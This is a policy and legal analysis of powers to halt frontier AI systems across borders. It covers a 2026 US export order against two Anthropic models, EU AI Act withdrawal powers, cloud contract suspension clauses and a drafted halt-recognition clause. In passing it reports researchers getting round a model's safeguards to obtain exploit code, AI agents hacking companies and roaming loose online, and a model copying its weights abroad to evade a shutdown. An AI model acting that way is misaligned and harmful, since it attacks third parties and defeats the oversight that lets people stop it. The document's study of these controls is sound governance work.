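In the summer of 2022, FINMA began intensive meetings with Credit Suisse's crisis management group, the standing group of home and main host authorities. It took the members through the valuations, the draft order and the restructuring plan, and told them that a merger was possible. The FSB credits these contacts with winning the hosts' support for the proposed resolution.

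FINMA did not invite two important American authorities, the SEC and New York State's financial regulator, to join the group until November 2022, after the first run. The state regulator had authority over Credit Suisse's New York branch. The SEC took time to join because the commissioners themselves had to approve the group's cooperation agreements. A bank that has sold bail-in bonds to American investors will eventually need the SEC, so there is little reason to wait for a crisis before inviting it.

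Outside the group, FINMA also briefed a separate college of Asia-Pacific supervisors, whose markets would open first on Monday, and this helped them coordinate their public statements. The FSB nevertheless thought that FINMA should have contacted more authorities, including those in countries that would feel only indirect effects.

The write-down of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds made investors elsewhere question whether their own AT1 bonds could lose everything while shareholders were paid. The Bank of England, the HKMA and the EU's Single Resolution Board all issued statements to reassure the market. A country's exposure to that kind of shock depends on what its own banks have issued and what its investors hold, and may have little to do with how many branches the failing bank has there.

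In a later survey of authorities, the FSB found that they had shared information through supervisory colleges in 2023 before the crisis management groups became active. Channels set up in calm conditions worked well, mainly because the authorities had already agreed on confidentiality terms. Respondents also suggested considering time zones and where a bank has issued securities when deciding whom to inform.

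### What Switzerland is changing

In June 2025 the Swiss government outlined reforms that would require banks to hold more capital against their foreign subsidiaries and to prepare collateral so that they can borrow more from central banks in a crisis. The reforms would also let FINMA intervene earlier, fine banks and impose surcharges on those that prepare badly for a crisis. The government planned to open consultation on most of the draft laws in the summer of 2026.

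It also wants more resolution options and more legal certainty about using them. In 2023 FINMA had prepared only a bail-in. It had not planned to sell Credit Suisse through resolution because the bank seemed too large and complex, but by the weekend the government wanted a sale. Even a planned sale would still have required emergency law to override UBS's shareholders, because FINMA has no power over the shareholders of a healthy buyer. The Key Attributes do not call for such a power.

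UBS (2026), which has an interest in the outcome, denies that it benefits from an implicit state guarantee and argues that its capital, loss-absorbing debt and resolvability protect taxpayers. On paper, Credit Suisse could have said much the same. But Switzerland no longer has a second bank large enough to take over UBS, so if UBS fails and no foreign buyer appears, the choice will be between the untested bail-in and nationalisation.

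## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models, and other powers to halt AI

The United States has already used a national order to shut down an AI service worldwide. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the American developer Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic cut off every customer in every country, and no foreign court or regulator had to cooperate. The government withdrew the order 18 days later.

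### From the letter to the cut-off

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Both are built on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

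The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the order was a last resort (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the order a misunderstanding.

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time. As quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, it required the company to get a licence to transfer either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", which included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement applied immediately and had no end date. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction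 was necessary.

American customers could lawfully have kept their access, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, announced a cut-off about four hours after the letter arrived. According to the copy of its notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Amazon had offered Fable 5 from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm (AWS News, 2026), so the US order also ended a service in Sweden that night.

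### The disputed legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation requires, and had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The licensing requirement worked as a halt order because Anthropic had no licence.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods and technology from military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every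 foreigner in the world.

It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives an answer, not the model. The government could reply that a rival might collect enough answers to train an imitation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

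In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still considered the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later. The withdrawal left Legion with much less to gain from the suit, and may well have allowed the Commerce Department to avoid a ruling on its legal theory.

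### Why the order needed no recognition

A stay on Tarn Bank's swaps may need an English court's support because a fund in London can end its swap just by sending a notice. Anthropic's foreign customers had no such power, because they depended on Anthropic to keep the service running. If they thought it had broken a contract, they could at most sue for damages later.

All the companies that could switch the models off were subject to American law. Anthropic is American, and so are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the cloud companies that distributed Fable 5. Lutnick wrote only to Anthropic, and Amazon acted at Anthropic's request. If Anthropic had refused, the Commerce Department could presumably have written to the cloud companies too.

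Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, describes other cases of similar pressure. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Khan reportedly lost access to an email account hosted by Microsoft. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, although the Treasury never finalised the measure. American cloud companies now offer European customers terms meant to slow a foreign shutdown, but Chavez notes that a sanctions order overrides any contract.

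This kind of power weakens once someone abroad has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order also covered transfers of the models between or within foreign countries. The United States was therefore claiming authority over copies abroad.

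Suppose a Swedish company had been running a licensed copy of Fable 5 on its own servers in Stockholm and refused to stop. The Commerce Department could have threatened the company with penalties and restricted its American suppliers, but it could not have switched off the servers itself. It would have needed help from the Swedish authorities, or an earlier promise from the company that was enforceable in a Swedish court.

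The order could not restrict substitutes either, so a customer who lost access on Friday could have switched to a Chinese model by Monday. Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

### Access stopped but training did not

The order did not require Anthropic to stop training AI systems, delete the two models or shut down its data centres. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and its American employees could lawfully keep working with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction on foreign staff may have slowed that work. Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

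A halt to training would be much harder to check. When Fable 5 disappeared, millions of customers noticed, and websites that track outages recorded the time to the minute. A training run has no customers to notice whether it has stopped, so if a developer ignored an order to stop one, the government might learn of it only from an employee, an inspector or the company that rented out the chips.

### How the government lifted the order

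Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring general access the next day.

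By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks harmful requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic made broader promises too:

- Government testers will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.
- Anthropic will notify the government quickly of significant ways round its safeguards.
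- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.

It is hard to tell which of these were conditions for lifting the order. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the decision came after Anthropic agreed to steps to limit abuse of Fable 5's cyber capabilities. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details.

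The government was in a strong position in these talks because it had never said what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and Anthropic lost customers every day without an agreement. Anthropic also had no end date to wait for, unlike a bank's counterparties during a stay. A government that wanted foreign companies to promise in advance to obey its halt orders would probably have to give up some of that advantage.

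### The allies' response

The European Commission objected within two days. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 governments were "quite annoyed and upset".

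Before the order, Anthropic had given organisations in more than 15 countries, including health, power and water providers, access to Mythos so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. The order was meant to keep adversaries from using the model for hacking, but it also stopped allies from using it for defence.

The G7 leaders were about to meet at Evian in France. Diplomats cited by Rose, Rinke and Payne in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* said that several delegations had raised the matter with Lutnick around the opening dinner on 15 June. They discussed a way for "trusted partners", either countries or companies, to use the most advanced American models. Two days later President Macron said he expected progress in the coming weeks, according to Stargardter in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

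Lutnick used the same phrase in the letter of 26 June, but Anthropic described the organisations it could now supply as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. When the order ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners. The general withdrawal of the order restored Fable 5 to foreign customers, which removed much of the urgency. No formal channel for allies seems to have been set up afterwards.

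The Swiss regulator FINMA went through its plan for Credit Suisse with foreign authorities months in advance because it needed them to recognise a bail-in. The ability to refuse recognition gives a host country some bargaining power. The United States didn't need other countries to recognise its order, so it had less reason to consult them. On 14 June the Commission was still working out what the order meant for European users.

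### Was the order too broad?

Sacks justified the order by saying that the danger was serious and Anthropic would not deal with it. He said the flaw gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". If he was right, waiting for a carefully drafted rule could have been dangerous. He also wrote that the administration hoped to see Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026).

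Anthropic, however, gave the exploit task from Amazon's report to eight other models, including older and weaker ones of its own, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a report in The Times that some of the officials involved later considered the document that had caused the alarm misleading.

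Even if the danger was real, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to limit it. An American criminal could have used the same trick, and the order would not have cut off that person's access. The order removed the danger only because Anthropic went further than it required. An order covering only users in the countries named in the regulation would have fitted the legal grounds better, although users there could have disguised their location.

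S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one. Chavez proposes limits on cut-offs that affect allies. The government would normally give notice, name its legal authority and allow time to fix the problem. It would choose the narrowest restriction that met the concern, and systems that hospitals and other essential services rely on would keep running. A faster procedure would remain available for real emergencies.

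These are sensible limits, but the emergency procedure would need a strict definition. The Commerce Department would surely have called 12 June an emergency.

### Other powers to halt AI

The EU can already order a model off its market, and two American proposals would go further than the June order did.

| Power | What it could stop | When it would need help abroad | State in early December 2026 |
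|---|---|---|---|
| US export control letter | Foreigners' access to a named model | A foreign company has a copy and refuses to stop | Used in June, then withdrawn |
| EU AI Act | Sale or supply of a model in the EU | The developer refuses and has little to lose in Europe | In force since August |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operation of a frontier model after a catastrophic incident | A copy is running on a foreign provider's machines | Bill, introduced in July |
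| Amodei's proposal | Risky training | The training takes place abroad | Proposal, published in November |

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can back such a request with fines. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

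The Commission gave itself a faster option in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August. It can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

The Commission does not appear to have ordered any model off the market so far. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, prefers to begin with informal talks. The office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin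 (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

An American developer with many European customers would probably obey a withdrawal order and cut off those customers itself. The order would then work abroad for much the same reason as Lutnick's did, because the developer would have too much to lose by ignoring the government that issued it. But the Commission's power concerns the European market. If an agent running in Virginia attacks a company in Paris, taking the model off sale in Europe does not stop the attack. The Commission would need the developer's cooperation or American help to stop it.

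The AI Kill Switch Act addresses that danger more directly. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July (Yona, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

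*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, uses as its main example an incident in which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It describes the models as loose on the internet for four days. An order to the developer is enough while such a model still depends on the developer's machines, but it might not be if the model had copied its weights to a rented server in another country.

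Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a different kind of halt power. He wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In November, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would also let the government block risky training runs, and would require risk assessments and outside testing.

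Of these powers, a power over training is the most likely to need to take effect abroad. A developer can train a model in any country with enough chips and electricity, even if it has no customers there. American law would still bind an American developer that rented a data centre overseas, and it would probably obey. But if a developer ignored the order or was based elsewhere, the United States would depend on the data centre's owner to carry out the order, and that owner might be a foreign company with little American business to lose.

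## What cloud and compute contracts say about government-ordered suspension

A data centre owner that receives a foreign halt order has to check its contract with the customer as well as the law. Standard cloud terms generally let the provider cut off a customer, but at least one large AI developer has negotiated much tighter limits on when its provider can do so. None of the six contracts compared below lists a foreign government's halt order among its grounds for suspension.

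### Standard terms

Amazon's cloud business can terminate a customer's account immediately "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities" (AWS, 2026). The clause does not specify which governments count, and a request need not be binding. But AWS requires a law or a binding order before it gives a government its customers' data. On this wording, a letter from a foreign ministry with no power over AWS would be enough for the company to close an account, but not to hand over files from it.

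This is the broadest ground in any of the six contracts, but termination is a crude way to carry out a halt. AWS normally keeps a former customer's data for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it. It promises neither when it terminates at a government's request, so a developer could lose its model weights because of an order that a court later overturned. Suspension would be easier to reverse, but AWS would need a different reason for it, such as a security risk to a third party or its own possible liability.

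Google's October 2025 terms (Google, 2025) allow immediate suspension if Google reasonably believes that "any applicable law" requires it. Google lifts the suspension once the cause is resolved and, if the customer asks, explains the reason unless the law forbids it. A foreign halt order would allow suspension under these terms only if the foreign law applied to Google, for instance because Google ran the data centre in that country. The words "reasonably believes" give Google some protection if it is wrong about whether the law applies.

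Microsoft's subscription agreement for its Azure cloud, last updated in March 2019, does not list a government order as grounds for suspension. Neither do the public *Terms of Service* (2022) of CoreWeave, an American company that specialises in renting out AI chips. The omission probably matters little when the provider's own government gives the order, because courts rarely make a company break the law to keep a contract. But when a foreign government gives the order, the provider may have only the contract to rely on.

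A halt order could also take effect through the customer's own contractual promises. CoreWeave's customers agree to obey all applicable laws, national and international, and CoreWeave may suspend reserved capacity immediately if a customer materially breaks its terms. AWS has similar terms. Suppose a developer in country A defies A's halt order and keeps training on CoreWeave's chips in country B. The order may not bind CoreWeave, but it binds the developer, so defying it arguably breaks the contract. CoreWeave could then suspend the developer's capacity without anyone in B recognising the order. The developer would no doubt reply that A's law was not "applicable" to computers in B.

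AWS's customers also promise to follow export and sanctions laws, including those that apply to an American company. The promise names the US Export Administration Regulations, even for a Swedish customer, who contracts with AWS's Luxembourg subsidiary under Luxembourg law. This is the closest thing to a recognition clause in the six contracts. It would cover an American halt order issued under those regulations, but would cover a British order only if Britain also used export controls.

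### Who pays, and who keeps the data

Customers bear most of the cost of a stop under standard terms. AWS can choose to charge for the period of suspension, and Google generally owes no refund when it terminates. All four sets of standard terms limit damages to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) describes a similar pattern among AI vendors, citing research from Queen Mary University of London. The vendors often treat a government order as force majeure, an event beyond their control that excuses them from performing, while the customer usually has to keep paying. A provider on such terms risks little from customer lawsuits if it obeys a foreign order.

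Data export is harder to reconcile with a halt. In its public terms, CoreWeave tells customers to export what they want to keep before an account closes. European customers also have rights under the EU's Data Act, which is meant to make changing cloud providers easier. CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* covers their orders from 12 September 2025. If a developer can retrieve its weights from a provider that has stopped serving it, the halt may only cause the developer to move to another provider.

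The governing law varies too. CoreWeave uses New York law and Google's main terms use California law, while AWS's governing law depends on the customer's country. Disputes over the same AWS clause could come before courts in Luxembourg and Tokyo and a private arbitrator in the United States. Hong Kong's banks had the opposite problem, because so many of their contracts were governed by English law alone.

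Cloud companies can easily change their standard terms. AWS can amend its agreement by posting a new version on its website, and CoreWeave can change its public terms without notice, whereas ISDA needed a signed letter from every party. A few cloud companies could therefore quickly introduce a halt clause for many customers. But the developers most likely to receive a halt order may buy computing power under negotiated contracts.

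### What Meta and OpenAI negotiated

CoreWeave has disclosed two of these contracts in filings with the SEC, leaving out prices and some other terms. CoreWeave's December 2023 *Master Services Agreement* with Meta lets CoreWeave suspend the service without liability if a court or government demand "requires CoreWeave to do so". Where the law allows, CoreWeave must tell Meta as soon as possible, so that Meta can seek a remedy before the suspension starts.

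CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, begins with a ban on suspending the service and then lists exceptions. Two of them concern governments:

- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires CoreWeave to suspend;
- a legally binding demand from a regulator with oversight authority over CoreWeave or one of its affiliates.

Neither exception is limited to American authorities. If CoreWeave had a British subsidiary, a binding demand from that subsidiary's regulator could justify a suspension, but an informal request would not be enough. CoreWeave could suspend service only to the extent needed to comply with the demand.

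An order addressed only to OpenAI would not be enough either. The June order went to the developer alone, and the developer obeyed. If OpenAI defied a similar letter, CoreWeave could not act on the letter, and the government would have to order CoreWeave to stop as well. CoreWeave also could not rely on OpenAI's breach of the law, because the contract denies it any right to terminate for unlawful use. CoreWeave has only an indemnity, which is OpenAI's promise to cover certain losses.

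The table applies the four contracts that mention government orders to three situations.

| Contract | Binding order to the provider | Informal request from a foreign government | Order to the customer alone, which it defies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | May terminate at once | May terminate at once | May suspend for a material breach |
| Google | May suspend at once | May terminate with 30 days' notice, as it may for any reason | May terminate with 30 days' notice |
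| CoreWeave with Meta | May suspend | May not suspend | May terminate if Meta does not remedy a material breach in time |
| CoreWeave with OpenAI | May suspend | May not suspend | May not suspend or terminate |

While a suspension lasts, CoreWeave must make its best efforts to restore OpenAI's service. It must also help OpenAI challenge a law enforcement order if OpenAI wishes, and report when the cause of the suspension "has abated or can be circumvented". That wording makes sense for a power failure, but if it were applied literally to a halt order, the provider would have to look for a way around the order while obeying it.

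The provider also loses money. OpenAI pays nothing for the missing service unless its own breach was the sole cause of the suspension. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026) gives the example of a compute contract with five years and $2 billion in payments remaining. On OpenAI's terms, a 30-day halt to such a contract would cost the provider about $33 million. If the halt counted as force majeure, the customer could cancel the affected order after 30 days and recover its unused prepayments.

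Obeying a foreign order that fits neither exception could cost the provider far more. The contract caps most claims at an undisclosed amount but sets no cap for wilful misconduct, and OpenAI would surely argue that a deliberate suspension qualifies. The provider therefore has strong financial reasons to keep running the systems of a developer that a government might most want to stop.

Two contracts from one company cannot show a trend, but Bristows advises customers with large deals to seek some of the same protections, including proper notice, efforts to overcome the disruption and quick restoration of service.

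### May stop, or must stop

If a foreign ministry sends AWS a letter about a customer, AWS's customer agreement allows it to close the account or ignore the letter. But a fund that has signed an ISDA protocol must comply with a stay.

Some compute contracts contain a duty to obey the law. CoreWeave promises OpenAI that it will comply with all laws that apply to its services, and Google makes its customers a similar promise. But a provider owes this duty to its customer, and a customer under a halt order would be the least likely to sue to enforce it. AWS and Google also give outsiders no rights under their contracts, with minor exceptions, so a government could not enforce these terms itself. The duty to stop therefore has to come from a law that binds the provider.

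Providers' broad discretion also worries customers. Chavez points out that SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without an order from the US government. A provider can also get a user cut off without formally suspending anyone. Microsoft first told the British Parliament that the International Criminal Court had itself disconnected its sanctioned prosecutor from his email. Microsoft corrected this after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely.

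### Europe's protection against foreign shutdowns

European customers and governments want foreign governments to have fewer ways to stop their services. According to Chavez, Microsoft has pledged to challenge orders that would suspend its European operations. It will also keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop those operations.

A lawsuit may only delay an American order, but the delay could let a training run finish. The Swiss copy could be a bigger obstacle to a halt, because Microsoft could obey the order in full while a partner kept the service running.

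American companies sell protection against foreign shutdowns as "sovereign cloud". EU residents operate AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, which is governed separately from AWS's other regions. AWS plans eventually to have only EU citizens operate it. Google offers data centres run by local partners and an air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to outside networks. Google could stop sending updates to an air-gapped cloud, but presumably could not switch it off remotely.

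In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a package on technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim of the package was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The act would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. The lowest requires infrastructure to be in the EU, and the highest requires control of the whole supply chain, free of interference from outside the EU. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for sensitive work and, in some cases, replace foreign services with European ones. The law firm Bristows thinks the proposal could also influence private buyers.

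Chavez doubts that a European-owned cloud would give much protection against American cut-offs, because it may still run on American chips, software and updates, which Washington can restrict. That objection is fair over several years, but installed chips keep working when deliveries stop, so restricting supplies would be a poor way to halt a dangerous system overnight.

The act could also work directly against a halt clause. A provider that promised to honour American halt orders would probably struggle to reach the top level, because a foreign authority could stop its service. Some public bodies might then have to refuse providers that had the clause, instead of using their purchasing to spread it.

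None of this stops European governments from halting AI in Europe. A European-owned provider with its machines in Europe is easier for the Commission to control than an American one. Each government would have more power at home but less abroad, so it would more often need other governments to recognize its halt orders.

### When obeying a foreign order is illegal

A host country that refuses to recognise a bank stay normally leaves counterparties free to honour it, but a blocking statute forbids people to comply with certain foreign laws.

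The EU's blocking statute, adopted in 1996, lists American laws that EU companies may not obey. After a revision in 2018, the list covered sanctions on Cuba and Iran. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying one of these laws can ask the Commission for an exemption.

A dispute between Bank Melli Iran and Telekom Deutschland shows how the EU's ban on complying with listed US sanctions laws affects contracts. Telekom provided phone and internet services to the bank's Hamburg branch, and Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. Telekom terminated the contracts after the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the ban can apply even if no American authority has ordered the company to act. A company may normally terminate a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that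 it was obeying a listed law, it must prove otherwise. A court can cancel the termination, but it must consider whether doing so would affect the company disproportionately.

Telekom's right to terminate did not protect it if it had used that right to comply with American sanctions. A cloud company that suspended a customer under a clause naming a foreign government's orders would struggle to deny that it was complying with them, so a contractual halt clause might not protect it either.

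The 2018 list did not include American export controls on AI, so it would not have stopped a European host from following the June order. But the Commission can add laws to the list unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Since 2021, China's commerce ministry has had a more flexible power to forbid compliance with foreign measures that it considers an unjustified restriction on Chinese companies' dealings with other countries. A Chinese company that suffers losses as a result of compliance can sue whoever complied. British ministers have been able to issue comparable bans since 1980. A provider with business in two such countries could face penalties whether or not it suspended service.

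### Continuity and the ability to halt

Customers have good commercial reasons to resist suspension. Mayer Brown notes that AI companies often commit to several years of minimum payments, and that moving their work to another provider can take substantial engineering. AI chips are scarce, so a company that loses its capacity may be unable to replace it on similar terms within a reasonable time. Ordinary service credits, which are small discounts on the next bill, may fall far short of the loss. Customers also face the political risk that a foreign government will cut off a hospital or a ministry during a dispute unrelated to safety.

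A halt order works only if someone who controls the machines can stop them quickly and is willing to do so over the customer's objections. A pledge to fight suspension orders, a spare copy of the code and an air-gapped data centre all protect against a bad order, but they obstruct a justified one just as well. The firmest promise not to halt a service is to remove the ability to do so. Chavez recalls that in 2007 the United States committed to building GPS satellites that could not degrade the civilian signal. That was sensible for navigation, but a similar promise for AI would leave nobody able to act in an emergency.

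Baker McKenzie recommends that companies consider building in a way to switch between several AI models, in case an order makes one unavailable. This could reduce opposition to halts, because a hospital with a working substitute has less reason to oppose a halt. But a developer that spreads its own training across providers in several countries can make a halt harder to carry out, since each provider may need a separate order.

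Even OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave does not promise uninterrupted service. It lets CoreWeave suspend service under a binding order from its regulators, but limits which authorities' orders qualify and requires CoreWeave to explain and shorten any suspension. A foreign government that wants a large developer to accept its halt orders will probably have to offer similar protection.

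## A halt recognition clause for compute contracts, drafted and tested

A halt recognition clause would be a contract term in which a compute provider and its customer agree in advance to carry out a named foreign authority's halt order. The bank clauses are a useful model, but they recognize stays, which prevent a counterparty from terminating a contract that the bank is still performing. A halt order would instead require the provider to stop performing its contract.

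### Published proposals

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers help enforce AI rules by keeping records of customers who use very large amounts of computing power, checking what kind of work they are doing, and cutting off those who break the rules. Providers can easily cut off an account, but in 2024 they could not switch off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. The proposal relies mainly on new legislation and leaves the legal problems of working across borders to later research.

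*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, and none covers servers, chips or the power supply. Perez proposes legislation that would let an agency order compute providers to interrupt specified activity by AI agents when serious harm is imminent. Each order would include reasons and conditions for restarting, and would expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it. Anyone affected could get a prompt review.

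Such a statute would still not bind a provider in another country. But Perez also calls for a plan, agreed before a system goes into use, that binds everyone whose cooperation is needed to stop it. A contract clause is one way to make that plan binding across borders. The clause below is hypothetical, like Tarn Bank, and combines these proposals with terms that banks and their counterparties already use.

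### What changes when the order is to stop

A stay works even if a counterparty disobeys it. If a London fund sends Tarn a termination notice on Sunday, a court can rule months later that the notice had no effect and the swap never ended. Somebody has to switch off the machines while the danger lasts, because a court cannot undo a training run afterwards. A halt clause therefore depends much more than a stay does on what the provider's staff do at the time.

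A halt also costs the customer far more than a stay costs a counterparty, so the waiver of claims and the compensation matter more here than in a stay clause.

A bank in resolution wants its counterparties to honour the stay and will sue if they don't. In a compute contract, the provider makes its promises to the customer, who wants the machines to keep running, so the clause has to give someone other than the customer the right to enforce the halt.

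The FSB's standard does give resolution authorities one power to stop performance, a moratorium that suspends a failing bank's payments to unsecured creditors and customers. Payments to clearing houses and payment systems are exempt. A halt clause needs similar protection for hospitals and other essential services.

### The draft

| Element | Draft term | Nearest bank model |
|---|---|---|
| Named authorities | A schedule lists the authorities whose orders count. Others can join if their laws meet set conditions | The list of resolution regimes in the ISDA protocols |
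| Trigger and proof | A written order with a digital signature, which the provider confirms by calling a number in the schedule | The resolution order that starts a stay |
| Workloads covered | The accounts named in the order, above a set amount of computing power. Essential services get time to switch to a backup | The narrowed Article 55, which is strictest for debts that would bear losses |
| Duty to suspend | The provider cuts outside network links at once and stops the work within an hour | None, though a moratorium comes closest |
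| Waiver of claims | The customer cannot sue the provider for obeying the order | The creditor's acceptance of a write-down |
| No relocation | Neither side moves the work or the model weights to other machines | ICMA's advice on stopping creditors from selling a debt to a buyer who has not accepted bail-in |
| Preservation of data | The provider keeps the weights, saved progress and logs. The contract and the reserved capacity survive | Service contracts that continue through a resolution |
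| Time limit and renewal | 72 hours. The authority can renew for up to seven days at a time, with fresh reasons, unless a host government objects | The two-day stay |
| Compensation | The ordering government pays the provider's fees during the halt, and the customer's losses if a court finds the order unlawful | The right to be no worse off than in a liquidation |
| Flow-down | The provider puts the same clause in its contracts with data-centre owners and other subcontractors | The separate signature that ISDA requires from guarantors |
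| Enforcement | A listed authority can sue the provider. The customer challenges the order in the authority's own courts | The Oak loan rulings, which left creditors to the Portuguese courts |

The provider has to verify only that the order is genuine, not that the AI system is dangerous. But with a one-hour deadline, a forged order would be effective sabotage. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly asks can be hijacked as easily as it can be halted. The draft therefore requires a phone call as well as a signature.

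Providers can cut off accounts more easily than individual models, so customers would have to keep large training runs in separate accounts from services that other people rely on. The clause could take its size threshold from SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024. The bill's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), covers clusters that can perform at least 10^20 operations per second and have very fast internal networks.

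A complete exemption for essential services would be too generous, since a hospital might be using the dangerous model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) takes a better approach and would have officials writing its rules consider whether companies must be able to move essential services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

That bill would also require a company to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of how it has been running. Perez points out that cutting the power can destroy such records. The draft clause suspends the work and keeps everything in place, so a mistaken halt is easy to reverse. During the halt, the customer loses its usual right to export its data, although a statutory right to change providers, such as the one in the EU's Data Act, might override the contract.

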